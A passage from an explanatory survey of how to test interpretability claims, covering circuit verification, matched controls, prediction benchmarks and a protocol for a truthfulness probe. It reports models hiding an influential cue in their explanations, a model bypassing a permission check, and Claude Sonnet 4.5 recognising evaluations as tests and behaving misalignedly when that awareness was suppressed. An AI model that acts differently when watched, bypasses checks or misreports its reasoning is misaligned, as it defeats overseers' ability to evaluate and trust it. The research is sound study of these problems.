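- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise
- v6 = 0

The pairs cancel, so the output always equals x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} gets every answer right, but it isn't minimal, because v1 alone still works when we remove v2 and v3 together. The circuit seems minimal if we remove only one component at a time, since each removal breaks it.

### Proofs about circuits

Sampling can't show that a circuit matches the model on inputs nobody tried. Hadad and colleagues address this with verification software, which can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. They join the circuit and the full model into one network that takes a single input and produces both outputs. The software then tries to prove that

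|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples, where δ is the largest difference they are willing to accept. A second kind of proof covers the replacement values. It guarantees that the circuit's output stays close to the model's whichever activations from the region they substitute for the removed components.

They compared circuits that passed on sampled inputs with circuits that carried the first kind of proof:

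| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
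| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits failed on some inputs close to the examples they had passed. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but proofs about replacement values took up to 90 minutes on average, while the ordinary searches took less than a second.

All of these models are image classifiers of the kind used in competitions for verification software. Hadad and colleagues tested no language models, and they acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art networks. Their proofs cover only small regions around particular images.

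Even with faster software, proving that a circuit matches the network on every possible input would not show that it is the only correct one. In the six-component network, we can prove this match for both {v1} and {v2, v4}, which have no component in common. Each computes x2 perfectly, and no smaller part of {v2, v4} does.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something different: that a circuit would stay the same if someone changed a few of the examples used to find it. They delete examples at random, repeat the circuit search many times, and keep only the components that nearly always appear. The number of changed examples the guarantee covers is

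r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of searches that must agree. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, removing or replacing any five examples would leave those components in the circuit. With p = 0.5, r is 0 and there is no useful guarantee. The method therefore has to work from small random subsets of the data.

This approach works with any search method, so researchers can apply it to language models. In GPT-2 Small, Anani and colleagues found circuits with up to 80% fewer connections that were at least as accurate as the uncertified ones. But their guarantee concerns stability, which does not imply faithfulness, since a search that ignored the data and always chose the same ten heads would be perfectly stable.

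### Stating the assumptions

Even a strong experimental result supports an explanation only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, distinguish validation from identification. Validation establishes what happened in a test, such as how much the output changed after a patch. Identification is the argument for why that result supports one mechanism rather than another.

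In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, patching along the misleading direction gave exactly the predicted output of 5. This result confirmed the prediction but did not identify the mechanism, because the patch had activated a dormant pathway.

Economists normally state the assumptions behind a causal claim so that others can dispute them. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, with five requirements:

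1. Make clear in the abstract whether the claim is about cause and effect or only about an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, measure how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

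For the indirect object circuit, a numbered list of assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway that matters for the task. Wang and colleagues' completeness check in effect tested this assumption, and the assumption failed. A numbered list would have made that result harder for later readers to overlook.

Lin and Liu also audited the literature. One person searched the main texts of ten papers and found no section on identification assumptions, although six papers discussed some of them. Two people examined a second sample of 30 papers and again found no such section. They judged that between 19 and 26 of these papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

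The figure of none out of 30 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two people worked from titles, abstracts and other basic information, so they could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. The search of the ten main texts is better evidence that these sections are rare, though it covered few papers and relied on one person's judgement.

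Disclosing assumptions requires no computation beyond the tests in the fourth requirement. It mainly prevents readers from mistaking a conditional conclusion for an unconditional one. A false assumption can still remain on the list if nobody tests it, and Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the section with boilerplate.

### Controls for a particular variable

A random direction is often too easy a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows this with an experiment on how models explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models almost never mentioned the expert.

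The cue might still affect the explanation internally without appearing in it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh trained a method to find directions that encoded which option the expert had named, then changed the activations along them while the model explained its answer. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue accurately (R² = 0.95), and changing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry.

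Eftekharizadeh then ran the same training procedure with the cue labels scrambled. The resulting direction contained no information about which cue was which, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from pushing the activations in the kind of direction this training produces, even with scrambled labels, which the random control alone would not have revealed.

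Eftekharizadeh recommends a different control for each kind of evidence:

- If a few components seem responsible for an effect, compare them with components of the same type, in the same layers, that matter equally for the model's output in general.
- If an activation from another run changes the output, insert one that carries a different value of the variable and check whether the result differs.
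- If a decoded direction changes the output, compare it with one trained on scrambled labels.

Researchers should also measure how large each edit was. In single-direction patching, the size of the edit is the difference between the source's and target's values along that direction, so two directions of length 1 can still produce unequal edits. If the difference is 4 for the tested direction and 1 for the control, patching the tested direction may have a larger effect simply because the edit is larger. A fourth model in the study passed one of the tests, but its edits were unequal in this way, so Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with that caveat.

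These controls require extra training and interventions for every claim. They also remove only the variable the researcher has thought of, so something correlated with it may still explain the effect. A result that fails its control leaves the claim unestablished, not disproved, because the model may use the information through a pathway nobody tested.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue more broadly that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine Spanish words might respond to doctors or to men, and no example in that data can show which. We would need sentences about men in other professions to find out whether the neuron reveals a bias.

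Much of this checking happens after publication, if it happens at all. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can post successful replications, failed replications and criticisms at any time. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and the community would turn the most useful practices into guidelines.

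Such a record would help when someone overturns an early result, because others could see which later claims relied on it. But many people would need to keep contributing, often without publishing a paper from that work. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour.

### Predicting what a change will do

A good explanation should help people predict something they don't already know. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools this way, using an automated system called CHIVE.

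CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. One AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour. Another edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

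The system turns these experiments into claims about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. A separate AI agent, the predictor, sees the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools to read the model's activations, up to five times per claim:

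- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes each activation in words.
- An SAE lists the most active features, with a short description of each.

The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
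| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement for Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight attempt by another AI agent to optimise the instructions.

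The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This lowered Opus's accuracy from 73% to 63% when the edit had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% when it didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims examined.

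A plausible description of a model's activations can be misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, which fits the name but doesn't explain why Gemma used it. Using that description, the predictor incorrectly forecast that changing the default would make no difference.

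This is good evidence that these tools add little when someone can read the conversation and the cause is a simple feature of the prompt. It does not cover activation patching or steering, which Karvonen and colleagues excluded because an intervention could come close to running the experiment itself. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide something, where the hidden concept often stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation.

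Prediction is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. The predictor did quite well from the conversation alone, with no information about the model's internals, and a correct account of some internal step may not help predict the effect of an edit. Still, using the test keeps researchers from assuming that a tool is informative because its output sounds right. The test is fairly cheap, at about $1.90 per investigation in fees for the investigating model.

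In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues apply them to Anthropic's reports on its models. If a report says a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate, this is reassuring mainly because it suggests the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims based on these tools as suggestive, and separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

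### Judging methods by practical tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, 2025) argues that researchers should judge their work by whether it helps with measurable tasks. The team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses a safety goal and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should indicate progress towards that goal.

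Its main example of what can go wrong is its own research on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, but it was unclear what lower error meant for understanding a model. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that probes built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

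The team's example of success is Anthropic's use of a simple method to find a problem that its existing tests alone had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on those tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

However, the team notes that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case changing it could have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened, but the practical success doesn't rule it out.

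A method can also do well on a proxy without achieving the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceived people strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response that broadly supports the new approach, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to stop serving its purpose. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who pursue a score will stop pursuing understanding.

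The first objection is a reason to change the tasks often and test on new kinds of data, as the team advises. The second seems too strong, because a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation. But a method can succeed on a task without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter improved people's decisions while misrepresenting every prediction. Practical tests are best at eliminating methods that don't help, and a method that passes still needs the controls above before anyone treats its output as an account of the model's mechanism.

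### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a probe finds a direction v in a language model's middle layers, and someone claims that "this direction carries truthfulness". The following protocol combines the standards above to test that claim.

1. **Make the claim specific.** "Carries" could mean that we can read truth from v or that the model uses v. A testable version is "when this model judges short factual statements in English, it uses its activation along v at layer 20 to decide whether they are true". Before running any tests, write down the assumptions, choose the measures and set aside the final test data. If no possible result would count against the claim, it isn't ready for testing.

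2. **Test the probe on new topics.** Train it on statements about cities and test it on statements about animals and inventions, including negative ones such as "Paris is not in France". If it works only for cities, it has probably learned something about cities. If it fails everywhere, there may be no linear signal at this layer, but the model could still represent truth elsewhere or in another form.

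3. **Rule out easier explanations of the probe.** Repeat the training with shuffled labels and on copies of the model with random weights. If these probes do as well, the original score says nothing about what the model has learned. Then separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it. True statements tend to be more common in text, so include unfamiliar truths and popular misconceptions. Also tell the model to answer falsely on half the prompts. If v follows the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth of the statement, the claim is wrong, although v may still be a useful predictor of the answer.

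4. **Intervene, with a matched control.** Replace the value along v in a false statement with its value from a true one, and measure the score for "True" minus the score for "False". Suppose the difference rises by 3, but an edit of equal size along a direction trained on scrambled labels raises it by 2. Only the remaining 1 is evidence about truth. If nothing remains, the model's use of v is "not established". It would be a mistake to conclude that the model ignores truth, since the edit may have been too weak or another copy of the information may have compensated.

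5. **Check how the intervention worked.** Ask for the answer as "A" or "B", and vary which letter means true. If the effect disappears, v may simply promote the word "True", which is also a possible explanation of some of Tiwari and colleagues' results. Next, check whether later neurons leave their normal range. If they do, and forcing them back removes the effect, the patch may have worked through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A normal range is reassuring but not conclusive, because Liu and Chen's in-range pathways often escaped this check.

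6. **Remove v.** Ablate the direction and see whether the model can still judge statements. If it can, v isn't necessary under these conditions, perhaps because of redundancy or self-repair. The claim should then be that v can influence the judgement, not that the model depends on it. If the model's judgements get worse, check that unrelated abilities have not deteriorated as well, since the ablation may have caused general damage.

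7. **Predict something new.** Choose a setting that played no part in the earlier steps, such as statements in another language or claims in the middle of a long conversation. Record which answers should change after an edit along v, and by how much, before running the experiment. Have someone who sees only the text make predictions too. If the predictions based on v are wrong, the claim applies only to the original setting. If they are right but no better than the reader's, v may be real, but this test gives no extra reason to believe in it.

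8. **Look for a rival.** Train a second probe with different data or a different method, and put its direction through the same steps. If both directions pass and are nearly parallel, the difference hardly matters. If they are far apart, "this direction" is too specific. The model may use a larger subspace that contains both, or one of them may have passed for the wrong reason, and the next experiment should be one in which the two directions predict different outputs.
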